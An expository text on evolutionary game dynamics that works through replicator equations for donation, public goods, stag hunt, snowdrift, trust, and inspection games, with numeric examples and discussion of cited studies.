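Cooperators decline in the donation game, and in any other game in which defecting strictly dominates, whether players compare expected payoffs or the results of single games. The defector always has the higher expected payoff. In single games, a cooperator can do better than a defector by drawing a better partner, but the two players are equally likely to draw each other's partners instead, and then the defector is ahead by a larger margin.

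Each draw, in which a cooperator and a defector each meet a partner, has a mirror image in which they swap partners. The defector's leads in the two draws add up to what defecting gains against one partner plus what it gains against the other, and both gains are positive. So whenever the cooperator is ahead in one draw, the defector is further ahead in the other. If a larger lead never makes copying less likely, at least as many players switch to defection as away from it across the two draws. When both partners are of the same type, the defector is ahead in both draws, and the net flow is towards defection as long as players copy those ahead of them more often than those behind.

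How fast cooperators die out depends on the imitation rule. With b = 3 and c = 1, their share falls from 90 to 1 per cent in about 27 time units under proportional imitation and 14.7 under the Fermi rule with β = 1 and expected payoffs. The same fall takes 9.7 time units if players always copy anyone whose last result was better than their own.

Loginov extends the last of these results to games with more than two strategies. Under "imitate if better" with single results, growth rates no longer follow average payoffs, but a strategy strictly dominated by another single strategy still vanishes. Against the same co-player, the dominating strategy gets a better result, so its users are copied more often and switch less often when their results are compared with a third player's.

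Under these rules, players compare payoffs and choose at random whom to observe, and both features matter for the argument. Mertikopoulos and Viossat show that strictly dominated strategies can survive when players ignore their own payoff and choose whom to observe in a way that favours rare or common strategies.

### The four outcomes with two strategies

Many games in which people can help each other have no dominant strategy. The usual labels for the four payoffs are R (reward), S (sucker's payoff), T (temptation) and P (punishment).

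| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from cooperating | R | S |
| Payoff from defecting | T | P |

The difference in expected payoffs is

g(x) = x(R − T) + (1 − x)(S − P)

R − T is what a player gains by cooperating instead of defecting when the other player cooperates, and S − P is the gain when the other player defects. As x rises from 0 to 1, g moves in a straight line from S − P to R − T. It can therefore cross zero at most once, at

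x* = (P − S)/(R − S − T + P)

The signs at the two ends determine the outcome. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) distinguishes four cases. The table has two rows for dominance because either strategy can dominate.

| Case | R, S, T, P | g(x) | What happens to the cooperators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance of defection | 2, 0, 3, 1 | −1 | falls towards 0 from any start |
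| Dominance of cooperation | 3, 1, 2, 0 | 1 | rises towards 1 from any start |
| Threshold | 4, 0, 3, 2 | 3x − 2 | rises towards 1 if it starts above 2/3, falls towards 0 if it starts below |
| Coexistence | 3, 1, 5, 0 | 1 − 3x | moves to 1/3 from any mixed start |
| Neutrality | 2, 1, 2, 1 | 0 | stays where it is |

The threshold example is a stag hunt. With 70 per cent cooperators, cooperating earns 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 and defecting earns 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.7, so cooperation spreads. With 60 per cent, the payoffs are 2.4 and 2.6, so cooperation declines. Cooperation dies out from any starting share below two thirds, even though everyone would be better off if all cooperated. Game theorists call defection risk dominant in this game because it wins from the larger range of starting shares.

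The location of a threshold depends on the imitation rule more than the outcome under strict dominance does. In another of Loginov's examples, with payoffs of 10, 0, 3 and 3, the threshold is 0.3 under the replicator equation but 0.5 if players copy anyone whose last result was better.

The coexistence example is a snowdrift game. *Synergy and discounting of cooperation in social dilemmas* (Hauert, Michor and colleagues, 2006) describes two drivers stuck on either side of a snowdrift. If the other driver shovels, it is best to stay in the car. If the other driver stays put, it is better to shovel than to remain stuck. Each strategy does better than the other when it is rare, so neither can drive out the other. At the stable mixture, one third of the population cooperates and both strategies earn 5/3, well below the maximum average payoff of 3 that the population would reach if everyone cooperated.

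When cooperation dominates, a defector can still earn more than the cooperator it meets. With payoffs of 3, 1, 2 and 0, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator earns 1. But the defector would have earned 3 by cooperating, and cooperation spreads. The two strategies are neutral when a player's choice affects only the other player's payoff, as in a donation game with c = 0. Selection then doesn't change the shares, so in a finite population they change only by chance.

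### Public goods in random groups

In a group game, the expected payoff depends on how many co-players cooperate. If groups of G players form at random in a large population, each of a player's G − 1 co-players is a cooperator with probability x. The probability that exactly k of them cooperate is therefore binomial:

[(G − 1)! / (k! (G − 1 − k)!)] x^k (1 − x)^(G−1−k)

In the linear public goods game, each contribution of c returns rc/G to everyone in the group. Only the average number of contributors matters, and among the co-players it is (G − 1)x. A defector therefore expects

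P₂ = rc(G − 1)x/G

A cooperator has the same co-players on average, gets back rc/G from their own contribution, and pays c:

P₁ = rc(G − 1)x/G + rc/G − c

Subtracting gives

g(x) = −c(1 − r/G)

Balabanova, Duong and Han (2025), in *Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives*, work through the binomial sums in full. The share of cooperators follows the same curve as in a donation game with cost c(1 − r/G). If r is below G, cooperators die out from any start short of full cooperation. If r equals G, their share stays constant, and if r is above G, they take over. With four players, c = 1 and r = 2, cooperators earn 0.5 less than defectors, so their share takes 13.6 time units to fall from 90 to 1 per cent.

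When r exceeds G, cooperators can win although they always earn less than the defectors in their own group. With four players, c = 1 and r = 5, each defector in a mixed group earns exactly 1 more than each cooperator, because both receive the same amount from the pot and only the cooperator has paid in. Yet when half the population cooperates, the expected payoffs are 2.125 for cooperators and 1.875 for defectors. Cooperators tend to be in groups with more contributors, since they are contributors themselves, and some of their groups contain no defectors. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* identifies this as an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group is reversed overall.

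The paradox depends on having many groups. If a single group contains the whole population, every cooperator earns c less than every defector, so copying reduces cooperation even when r is larger than the population size. A defector would then earn more by contributing, but a player who copies others only sees that contributors earn less.

### Returns that rise, fall or need a minimum

Linear returns are convenient for modellers but may be rare outside the laboratory. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* cites the biologists Archetti and Scheuring, who knew of no linear public goods except those set up in experiments. Hauert and colleagues give a nonlinear example, in which yeast cells release an enzyme that breaks down food around them. The first cells to release it may save the group from starvation, but the enzyme from later cells adds less and less because the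 group is already well fed.

Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013) analyse such games in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* by listing the gains from switching. The gain d_k is what a player earns by contributing minus what they earn by not contributing when k co-players contribute. The function g(x) is the average of these gains, weighted by the binomial probabilities. Nearly all the weight is on d₀ when cooperators are rare and on the last gain when nearly everyone cooperates.

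Several conclusions follow from the signs alone:

- All-defection is stable if the first non-zero gain is negative.
- All-cooperation is stable if the last non-zero gain is positive.
- The number of rest points between 0 and 1 equals the number of sign changes in the list, or is smaller by an even number. With no sign change there is none, and with one sign change there is exactly one.

This saves a lot of algebra, because in groups of more than five players g can be a polynomial with no general solution formula.

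Hauert and colleagues model changing returns with a single number w. The first contribution in a group returns rc/G to everyone, the next one w times as much, the one after that w² times as much, and so on. Values of w above 1 represent synergy, and values below 1 represent discounting. The gain from switching is d_k = c(r w^k/G − 1), and these are its values for groups of four with c = 1:

| Contributing co-players | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Outcome |
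|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: r = 2, w = 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | cooperators die out |
| Synergy: r = 2, w = 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.13 | 0.69 | threshold at 0.52 |
| Discounting: r = 6, w = 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.63 | −0.81 | coexistence at 0.25 |

The rest point is at x* = [1 − (G/r)^(1/(G−1))]/(1 − w). In the synergy example, the first contributor gets back half of their contribution, as in the linear game, but when all three co-players contribute, a fourth contribution returns 1.69 to the person who makes it. If 52 per cent or more of the population contributes, copying spreads contribution to everyone else. In the discounting example, a lone contributor gets back 1.5 for a contribution of 1, so contributors never die out, but they settle at a quarter of the population because further contributions return too little to the people who make them.

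The curve has to bend enough for cooperators to survive, though. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* studies a game in which the multiplication factor rises linearly with the number of contributors. In groups of eight, if the factor rises from 4.5 for one contributor to 5.5 for eight, defection still strictly dominates. If it rises from 3 to 7, cooperators take over once they make up more than 62.5 per cent of the population. The factor stays below the group size of eight in both cases. The rule that cooperators die out when r is below G therefore applies only to linear games, because an extra contributor in the nonlinear game also raises the return on everyone else's contributions.

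Some public goods need a minimum number of contributors. Suppose that in a group of four, each contributor gives up 1, and everyone receives 3 if at least m players contribute and nothing otherwise. A player's contribution then determines whether the group receives the benefit only if exactly m − 1 others contribute. Contributing raises the player's payoff by 2 in that case and lowers it by 1 in every other case.

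| Minimum m | Gains d₀, d₁, d₂, d₃ | Threshold | Stable mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, −1, −1, −1 | none | 0.31 |
| 2 | −1, 2, −1, −1 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| 3 | −1, −1, 2, −1 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 4 | −1, −1, −1, 2 | 0.69 | none; above the threshold, cooperators take over |

When two or three contributors are needed, there are two sign changes and two rest points. If the share of contributors starts below the lower rest point, cooperators die out. If it starts above, the population moves to the upper one, where contributors and defectors coexist. Requiring more contributors makes it harder for cooperation to get started, but leads to more cooperation once it does.

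Two sign changes do not guarantee two rest points. With m = 2, the probability that a player's contribution is decisive is at most 4/9, reached when a third of the population cooperates. If the public good is worth 2 instead of 3, contributing brings in at most 2 × 4/9 ≈ 0.89 on average, less than the cost of 1. Cooperators then die out unless everyone cooperates at the start, even though a player who knew that exactly one other person was contributing would gain by contributing too.

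The outcome also depends on whether contributors still pay when the group misses the minimum. Peña and colleagues cover games in which they pay only if the group succeeds. With m = 2 and a good worth 3, the gains from contributing are then 0, 2, −1 and −1. The first non-zero gain is positive, so all-defection is no longer stable. The threshold at 0.16 disappears, and any mixed population settles at about 58 per cent cooperators.

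### Two common mistakes

Of the four two-player social dilemmas, only the prisoner's dilemma makes cooperators die out from every mixed start. Hauert and colleagues define a social dilemma as a game in which a group of cooperators does better than a group of defectors, but defectors do better than cooperators in any mixed group. Defectors must also do better in a mixed group than among themselves, and cooperators must do worse. For two players, four payoff rankings meet these conditions: the prisoner's dilemma (T > R > P > S), the snowdrift game (T > R > S > P), the stag hunt (R > T > P > S) and the game in which cooperation dominates (R > T > S > P).

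The same story can lead to different games when the numbers change. In a version of the snowdrift game, getting home is worth 3 to each driver, and drivers who both shovel split the cost. If clearing the road costs 2, then R = 2, S = 1, T = 3 and P = 0, and half the population ends up cooperating. If it costs 4, then R = 1 and S = −1, which is a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperators die out. Free-riders do better than the people they exploit in both cases, so this alone is not enough to predict extinction. In every public goods game above in which contributors always pay, a defector earns c more than a cooperator in the same group, even if cooperators take over. A modeller has to check whether a player would gain by switching strategy, given what the others are doing.

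The other mistake is to treat a share near zero as extinction, which the replicator equation never reaches. Viossat proves only that a strictly dominated strategy's share tends to zero. In the donation game with c = 1, each further tenfold drop takes about 2.3 time units, so cooperators at 1 per cent after 6.8 time units are at one in a million after 16. To predict when they go extinct, a modeller has to specify the population size.

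The distinction matters most when a strategy's fortunes can turn. In another game from Loginov, the payoffs are these:

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Strategy 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Strategy 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Strategy 2 strictly dominates strategy 3. Strategy 1 earns more than strategy 2 except against strategy 3, so it does better overall once strategy 3 is rare enough. Suppose 98 per cent of the population start with strategy 3 and 1 per cent with each of the others. Under the replicator equation, strategy 1 first falls to about seven users in a million at around time 5. It then recovers, reaches half the population at around time 18, and goes on to take over. In a population of 1,000 players who only copy one another, strategy 1 would almost certainly die out long before the recovery could begin.

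## Games with fixed roles: copying only within one's own role

In the trust game, the investor and the trustee choose from different strategies and earn different payoffs. The usual model therefore treats the two roles as two populations. Players interact with members of the other population but copy only members of their own, since an investor cannot use a trustee's strategy. This model suits buyers and sellers, or citizens and officials, as long as people seldom change roles.

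### One equation for each role

Suppose that players in the first role use strategy i with share xᵢ, and players in the second role use strategy j with share yⱼ. Each role has its own replicator equation, which compares a strategy's payoff with the average for that role:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (Pᵢ − P̄)

dyⱼ/dt = yⱼ (Qⱼ − Q̄)

Here P stands for expected payoffs in the first role and Q for those in the second. When players meet at random in pairs, one from each role, Pᵢ depends only on the strategy shares in the second population and Qⱼ only on those in the first, so the equations for the two roles are coupled.

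In a game with one role, adding the same number to every payoff doesn't change how the shares of strategies move. With two roles, a modeller can change the payoffs in more ways without affecting the motion. Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026) point out in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* that the motion stays the same if all strategies in one role gain the same extra amount against a given strategy of the other role, even if that amount differs between opposing strategies. For example, if trustees received 5 from somebody else whenever an investor declined to invest, both types of trustee would receive it, so the shares would move exactly as before.

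In the binary trust game, let yᵢ be the share of investors who invest and yₜ the share of trustees who are trustworthy. An investor who invests earns r from a trustworthy trustee and −1 from an untrustworthy one, so the expected payoff is

r yₜ − (1 − yₜ) = (1 + r) yₜ − 1

A non-investor earns 0. A trustee meets an investor who invests with probability yᵢ, and then earns r by sharing or 1 by keeping the money. The expected payoffs are r yᵢ for trustworthy trustees and yᵢ for untrustworthy ones, a difference of −(1 − r) yᵢ. With two strategies per role, the replicator equations become

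dyᵢ/dt = yᵢ (1 − yᵢ) [(1 + r) yₜ − 1]

dyₜ/dt = −(1 − r) yᵢ yₜ (1 − yₜ)

### How investing collapses

The second equation is never positive. While anyone invests, untrustworthy trustees earn more than trustworthy ones, and other trustees copy them.

Investing spreads while more than 1/(1 + r) of trustees are trustworthy (62.5 per cent when r = 0.6), because investors who invest then earn more than those who don't. But the more people invest, the more an untrustworthy trustee gains, so trustworthiness declines faster. Once the trustworthy share falls below the threshold, non-investors earn more, and investing declines from then on.

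Trustees have less reason to change as investing dies out, and none once nobody invests, because all trustees then earn 0 and none has a better-paid trustee to copy. Every state without investing is therefore a rest point, whatever the share of trustworthy trustees, and these states form a line. Rest points with a trustworthy share below 1/(1 + r) are stable. If a few players start to invest there, they lose money and soon give up, leaving slightly fewer trustworthy trustees. Rest points above 1/(1 + r) are unstable, because the first player to invest makes a profit and others copy them.

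The two corners where everybody invests are also rest points, but both are unstable. If all trustees are trustworthy, a single untrustworthy one earns 1 instead of r, and its behavior spreads. If all are untrustworthy, a single non-investor earns 0 instead of −1, and not investing spreads.

The share of trustees who must be trustworthy for investing to pay depends on the model's payoffs. In *Inter-role reciprocity in evolutionary trust game on square lattices* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), non-investors keep their money, and trustworthy trustees return a fixed fraction of a multiplied stake. If they return 40 per cent of a tripled stake, an investor gets back 1.2 for every 1 invested, so investing pays only if more than 1/1.2, or about 83 per cent, of trustees are trustworthy. Trust inevitably dies out in a well-mixed population, as Wang and colleagues say, but investing can spread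 for some time first if enough trustees are trustworthy at the start.

### A worked example

The path can be calculated without simulating it, because one quantity stays constant throughout:

(1 − yᵢ)^(1−r) × yₜ × (1 − yₜ)^r

To check this, take the logarithm and differentiate it, using the two replicator equations. The result is −(1 − r) yᵢ multiplied by

[(1 + r) yₜ − 1] + (1 − yₜ) − r yₜ

and these terms add up to zero.

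Let r = 0.6, and let the population start with half the investors investing and 90 per cent of trustees trustworthy. The constant is then 0.5^0.4 × 0.9 × 0.1^0.6 ≈ 0.1713. Investing peaks when the trustworthy share falls to 0.625. At that point (1 − yᵢ)^0.4 ≈ 0.494, so 1 − yᵢ ≈ 0.171 and about 83 per cent of investors invest. At the end no investors invest (yᵢ = 0), so yₜ (1 − yₜ)^0.6 = 0.1713. This equation has one solution on each side of 0.625, and the population ends at the lower one, 0.195.

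| Time | Investors who invest | Trustworthy trustees | Payoff from investing | Payoff of trustworthy trustees | Payoff of untrustworthy trustees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 5.8 | 83% | 62.5% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 10.9 | 50% | 27% | −0.56 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 18 | 1% | 19.6% | −0.69 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| end | 0% | 19.5% | none invest | 0 | 0 |

Investing looks successful at its peak if you count only investors, but by then the trustworthy share has fallen by more than a quarter. Everyone eventually earns 0, whereas both roles would earn 0.6 under full trust.

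Some trustworthy trustees survive because they earn the same payoff as untrustworthy ones when nobody invests. The logarithm of the ratio of trustworthy to untrustworthy trustees falls at the rate (1 − r) yᵢ. Because investing dies out, the ratio levels off above zero, here falling from 9 to about 0.24. If investing continued at any fixed positive level, the ratio would go to zero.

The population's final state depends on where it started, and starting with more trustworthy trustees can leave fewer at the end. If 99 per cent of trustees are trustworthy at the start instead of 90 per cent, investing climbs to more than 99 per cent and stays high for longer. This gives untrustworthy trustees more time to profit, and only about 5 per cent of trustees remain trustworthy.

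Part of the line is unstable. When nobody invests and 90 per cent of trustees are trustworthy, the population is at rest. But if 1 per cent of investors begin to invest, investing climbs to 66 per cent before it collapses, and the trustworthy share ends at about 27 per cent. In a model with occasional exploration, a population can therefore go through several booms in investing, provided that something other than copying raises the share of trustworthy trustees between booms.

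### Groups of investors and trustees

*The N-Player Trust Game and its Replicator Dynamics* (Abbass, Greenwood and Petraki, 2018) presents a group version of the trust game in which investors have to invest and players may copy across roles, so the investor role itself dies out. Ik Soo Lim and Naoki Masuda wanted to replace this version. In their group game, presented in *To Trust or Not to Trust*, investors may decline to invest and every player keeps the same role.

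A group consists of N_I investors and N_T trustees drawn at random from two infinitely large populations. Each investor invests either 1 or nothing. The first investment is worth 1, the second w, the third w² and so on, so w below 1 again means discounting and w above 1 means synergy. The trustees divide the total value equally. Untrustworthy trustees keep their part. Each trustworthy trustee earns r times that part and gives the same amount to those who invested, to be shared equally. An investor who invests also loses 1/N_T for each untrustworthy trustee in the group.

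When w = 1, an investor who invests earns the average payoff from playing the two-player game with each trustee in the group. If there are also equal numbers of investors and trustees, the two equations are identical to those of the two-player game, and the worked example applies unchanged.

Other values of w don't save trust either, although synergy or discounting can save cooperators in the public goods game. A trustee decides whether to share only after receiving the money, and sharing doesn't change the amount received. An untrustworthy trustee therefore always earns more than a trustworthy one, by (1 − r) times the amount each trustee received. Changing w affects only the size of this difference.

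A larger w does make investing attractive for longer, as these figures for five investors, five trustees and r = 0.6 show:

| w | Value of five investments | Trustworthy share needed for investing to pay, if all invest | Lead of untrustworthy trustees, if all invest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.77 | 75% | 0.22 |
| 1 | 5 | 62.5% | 0.40 |
| 1.3 | 9.04 | 48% | 0.72 |

With w = 1.3, investing survives until fewer than half the trustees are trustworthy. But the synergy also gives untrustworthy trustees a larger payoff advantage, and their share grows until investing is no longer profitable. When investing is rare, an investor usually invests alone and gains nothing from synergy, so the threshold on the line of rest points stays at 62.5 per cent for every w.

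### Rewarding trustworthy trustees

Lim and Masuda then add an institution that rewards each trustworthy trustee and covers the cost with a fee on all trustees. Both types of trustee pay the same fee, so it drops out of the replicator equation, and only the reward affects how their shares change.

A trustworthy trustee gives up the most when everybody invests, and the last column of the table gives this amount. If the reward is larger, trustworthy trustees earn more than untrustworthy ones whatever the investors do. They take over, investing then pays, and the population moves to full trust and full trustworthiness from any mixed start. For five investors, five trustees and r = 0.6, the reward must exceed 0.4 if payoffs are linear. In general the threshold is

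(1 − r) (w^N_I − 1) / [N_T (w − 1)]

which becomes (1 − r) N_I/N_T when w = 1.

A smaller reward can instead make the shares of investors and trustworthy trustees rise and fall in turn. Suppose w = 1 and the reward is 0.2. An untrustworthy trustee gains 0.4 yᵢ by keeping the money but forgoes the 0.2 reward, so trustworthiness spreads while fewer than half the investors invest and declines when more do. Investing spreads while more than 62.5 per cent of trustees are trustworthy. When few people invest, the reward makes trustworthy trustees more common. This attracts investors, whose money makes cheating worthwhile again, and the fall in trustworthiness drives the investors away.

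With linear payoffs, the population repeats the same cycle around a rest point where 50 per cent invest and 62.5 per cent are trustworthy. If it starts with 50 per cent investing and 90 per cent trustworthy, the share who invest swings between 3 and 97 per cent, and the share who are trustworthy between 27 and 90 per cent. Over a full cycle, both shares average their rest-point values.

The population never settles because nothing in the equations pulls it towards the equilibrium. In the snowdrift game, a strategy loses its advantage as it becomes common. With two roles and linear payoffs, however, the advantage of investing depends only on the share of trustees who are trustworthy, and the advantage of being trustworthy depends only on the share of investors who invest. A disturbance moves the population onto another cycle, where it stays.

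Any bend in the payoffs changes this:

- When w is below 1, each investor's return falls as more people invest. This feedback damps the swings, and the population spirals into a stable mixture. With w = 0.7 and a reward of 0.11, half the threshold for full trust, 34 per cent of investors invest and 67 per cent of trustees are trustworthy.
- When w is above 1, each investor's return rises as more people invest, and the swings widen. The population approaches each of the four corners in turn: from no trust to trustworthy trustees without investors, then to full trust, then to investors facing untrustworthy trustees, and back to no trust. The average shares never settle down, however long one waits.

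Closed cycles therefore occur only when payoffs are exactly linear, and a modeller who finds them should check whether they persist when the payoffs are slightly nonlinear.

Rewarding investors works less well. Any reward below 1 lowers the share of trustworthy trustees needed to make investing worthwhile, but investing still dies out unless trustees are rewarded too. A reward above 1 makes everybody invest, but all trustees become untrustworthy unless they are also rewarded.

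Lim and Masuda also ask whether trust still raises average payoffs once the institution's running costs are counted, since it must collect more than it pays out. With linear payoffs, this depends on the fee per unit of reward. For r = 0.6, full trust gives a higher average payoff than no trust and no institution as long as the fee is less than 4 per unit. With a fee of 1.5, the average payoff under full trust is about 0.5, compared with 0.6 if the institution had no running costs and 0 if trust collapsed. The scheme assumes that the institution can tell which trustees in a group are trustworthy, which Lim and Masuda note may be harder in groups than in pairs.

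A record of past behaviour can replace the institution. In *Coevolution of Trustful Buyers and Cooperative Sellers in the Trust Game*, Masuda and Nakamura (2012) study buyers and sellers with fixed roles, where some buyers check a seller's reputation. A seller who cheats then loses later business, so cheating no longer automatically gives the seller a higher payoff. They find that cooperation can prevail without a large share of buyers checking, and that many buyers don't distinguish good sellers from bad even then.

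### How fast each role learns

In a game with one role, scaling up all payoffs changes only how fast the population evolves. Multiplying only the trustees' payoffs by 10 in a two-role game makes only the trustees learn faster, which changes the path the populations follow. A modeller therefore has to choose how quickly one role learns compared with the other, and can easily make that choice by accident when setting the payoffs.

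*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) shows where the relative speed comes from. In this game, citizens decide whether to commit a crime and inspectors decide whether to inspect. At each step, a focal citizen plays a round against a focal inspector, and a model citizen plays a round against a model inspector. Each focal player then compares results with the model player in the same role and follows proportional imitation.

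How fast one role learns relative to the other depends on two choices. The first is Δ, the number by which the copying rule divides payoff differences. Ishikawa and Fontanari use the same Δ for both roles, the largest payoff difference that could make anyone in either role switch, so a gain of 1 has the same effect on a citizen as on an inspector. If each role had its own Δ, the role with the smaller payoff range would learn faster than the plain replicator equations imply.

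The second choice is how often each person reconsiders. One citizen and one inspector reconsider at every step, however many there are of each. With 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, an inspector who switches changes the inspectors' share by 1 percentage point, while a citizen who switches changes the citizens' share by 0.1. If 1,000 steps count as one unit of time, each citizen reconsiders once per unit on average and each inspector ten times. The large-population equations therefore divide the right-hand side for inspectors by the ratio of inspectors to citizens, here 0.1, so their share changes ten times as fast as it would if they reconsidered as often as citizens.

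This speed-up comes from the updating rule, not from small groups being quick learners. If every person reconsidered equally often, population size would not appear in the equations. The right version depends on the people being modelled.

The relative speed at which the two roles learn does not move the rest point. Suppose a crime earns a citizen 4, minus a penalty of 5 if an inspector catches it, while an inspection costs 1 and a catch earns the inspector 4. At the rest point, 25 per cent of citizens commit crimes and 80 per cent of inspectors inspect. The population cycles around this point, and the relative speed determines the shape of the cycle. If half the citizens commit crimes and half the inspectors inspect at the start, crime swings between about 3 and 67 per cent when both roles learn equally fast, and between 7 and 52 per cent when inspectors learn ten times as fast. Average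 crime over a cycle is 25 per cent in both cases. In small populations, however, chance ends the cycling, and the shape of the cycle affects which strategies survive.

In the trust game, the relative speed changes both the peak and the end state. If trustees learn q times as fast as investors, the exponent of (1 − yᵢ) in the conserved quantity becomes q(1 − r). From the same start as in the worked example, this gives:

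| Trustees' speed relative to investors' (q) | Peak of investing | Trustworthy trustees left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 26% |
| 1 | 83% | 19.5% |
| 1.6 | 74% | 16% |
| 10 | 55% | 1.4% |

The third row shows what happens if a modeller gives each role its own Δ. Investors' payoffs range from −1 to 0.6, so their Δ is 1.6, while trustees' payoffs range from 0 to 1, so their Δ is 1. Dividing each equation by its own Δ makes trustees learn 1.6 times as fast relative to investors. Investing dies out in every row because changing the relative speed doesn't change the signs of the payoff differences.

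Chance can make the relative speed of copying in the two roles matter much more. *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters* (Lim, 2020) simulates 50 investors and 50 trustees who copy within their roles and occasionally try a random strategy. Investors can invest any fraction of their money in steps of a tenth, and trustees can return any fraction of the tripled stake. If payoffs affect copying equally in both roles, trustees return nothing in the most common state. If payoffs affect investors ten times as strongly as trustees, whose choices then change almost at random, the most common state is full investment with trustees who return nearly everything. Investors respond quickly whenever trustees happen to return more than a third of the tripled stake, the point above which investing is profitable. Trustees gain by keeping more of the money, but payoffs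 affect their copying too weakly to bring returns back down quickly. This result requires a finite population, because under the replicator equations even a very weak effect eventually brings returns back down.

How fast each role learns can also decide which of two stable outcomes a population reaches. Biologists call it the Red King effect when a slower-evolving species gains the larger share of the benefits from a partnership. Suppose that buyers and sellers must agree on who pays for delivery. If they agree that sellers pay, a buyer earns 2 and a seller 1. If they agree that buyers pay, the payoffs are reversed, and if they disagree, both earn nothing. Suppose also that 90 per cent of each role start by insisting on the terms they prefer. A buyer who insists then earns 0.2 on average, while one who gives in earns 0.9, and the same is true for sellers. Players in both roles therefore start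 to give in, and the faster learners do so first. If buyers learn twice as fast, the population ends up with buyers paying for delivery, so sellers earn more.

The advantage passes from the slower role to the faster one if each role starts evenly divided between insisting and giving in. Insisting then earns a higher payoff than giving in, so the faster role moves towards its own preferred terms first and the slower role has to give in. Gokhale and Traulsen (2013) find in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* that group size can also reverse the effect, so slower evolution may be an advantage when two individuals interact and a disadvantage when several do.

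Lower stakes alone make a role adapt more slowly. *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (2025) models how junior and senior researchers settle on rules for listing authors. In the model, junior researchers have less at stake, so they keep their preference for listing authors by contribution for longer, which can pull everyone towards that rule.

In *When Less is More*, Vieira and Fontanari (2025) isolate the effect of stakes in a game where a sender reports a coin toss, truthfully or not, and a receiver believes the report or doesn't. The sender wins if the receiver ends up wrong about the toss, and the receiver wins otherwise. The share of senders who lie and the share of receivers who believe them both cycle around a half. If receivers have ten times as much at stake as senders, and both shares start at 60 per cent, the believers' share swings between 20 and 80 per cent while the liars'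 share stays between about 40 and 60 per cent. In finite populations, Vieira and Fontanari find that the role with less at stake is more likely to win in the long run.

### Fixed roles among real players

In experiments with strangers who meet once, Lim notes, investors hand over and trustees return substantial amounts, unlike the behaviour suggested by the trust game's end state. In *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour*, Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) test a related game with fixed roles, a centipede game in which two players take turns for up to six steps. On each turn, a player can either take 75 per cent of a growing pot, which ends the game, or pass. Passing is a form of trust, because the other player may take the larger share next.

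If both players care only about their own money and expect the same of each other, the first player takes the money immediately. Taking earns the most at the last step, so it also earns the most at the step before, and so on back to the start. Saponara and colleagues had 326 people play two rounds each in one of two versions. If nobody took the money, the players split the pot equally in one version and got nothing in the other. The researchers estimated that only about a fifth of games in each version ended at the first step. About a quarter of games reached the end in the equal-split version, compared with under 1 per cent in the other.

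They then fitted a pair of replicator equations, one for each role, to these results. The competing strategies differ in how likely a player is to take the money at each turn, so players act partly at random. Each player's payoff also includes a fraction of what the other player earns. The fraction that fits best is 0.1 for the version that ends with nothing and 0.4 for the version that ends with an equal split. With these values, the model reproduces the distribution of stopping points fairly closely.

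This is weaker support for the replicator equations than it may seem. The researchers fitted both parameters, randomness and concern for others, to the same data that the model then reproduces. Participants came from the same online pool in both versions, so the fourfold difference in their fitted concern for others probably reflects the game as well as the people. The comparison also uses only the model's resting state, and two rounds are too few to test the path towards it. Participants played only against people in the other role, so they had no one in their own role to copy. When they changed their choices between rounds, it was mostly because the other player had ended the first game before they could.

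## Games where players copy across roles or take turns in them

In the fixed-role model, an investor cannot become a trustee. But people choose to become financial advisers, and a firm that buys from one company sells to another. Some models allow for this through role-independent imitation, in which players may copy anyone and take on the role of whoever they copy. Others have everyone play both roles in turn, with a strategy for each.

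### Investors who turn into trustees

Abbass, Greenwood and Petraki's *The N-Player Trust Game and its Replicator Dynamics* describes a game with three strategies: investor, trustworthy trustee and untrustworthy trustee. Each investor hands over 1, and all the trustees divide the total equally. A trustworthy trustee pays the investors R₁ times the amount received and earns the same amount. An untrustworthy trustee earns R₂ times the amount received and pays back nothing. The multipliers satisfy 1 < R₁ < R₂ < 2R₁, so cheating earns the trustee more but leaves trustees and investors with less in total.

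Let x be the share of investors in the population and s the trustworthy proportion of the trustees. There are then v = x/(1 − x) investors per trustee, which is also the amount each trustee receives. The payoffs are

investor: R₁s − 1

trustworthy trustee: R₁v

untrustworthy trustee: R₂v

Investors earn more when a larger share of trustees are trustworthy, and trustees earn more when there are more investors per trustee. For example, if R₁ = 6, R₂ = 8, and the population is 10 per cent investors, 80 per cent trustworthy trustees and 10 per cent untrustworthy trustees, then s = 8/9 and v = 1/9. An investor then earns 4.33, a trustworthy trustee 0.67 and an untrustworthy trustee 0.89.

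The example shows that an investor can earn more than an untrustworthy trustee. This contradicts the original proof, which ranks untrustworthy trustees above investors in every case, and *An N-player Trust game* (Towers, O'Neill and colleagues, 2017), which calls being untrustworthy a dominant strategy. An untrustworthy trustee does always earn more than a trustworthy one if anybody invests. A population of untrustworthy trustees is still a Nash equilibrium, because a lone investor there would lose 1.

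All players now belong to one population, so there is a single average payoff P̄ and one replicator equation per strategy. With y and z for the shares of trustworthy and untrustworthy trustees, the equations are

dx/dt = x (R₁s − 1 − P̄)

dy/dt = y (R₁v − P̄)

dz/dt = z (R₂v − P̄)

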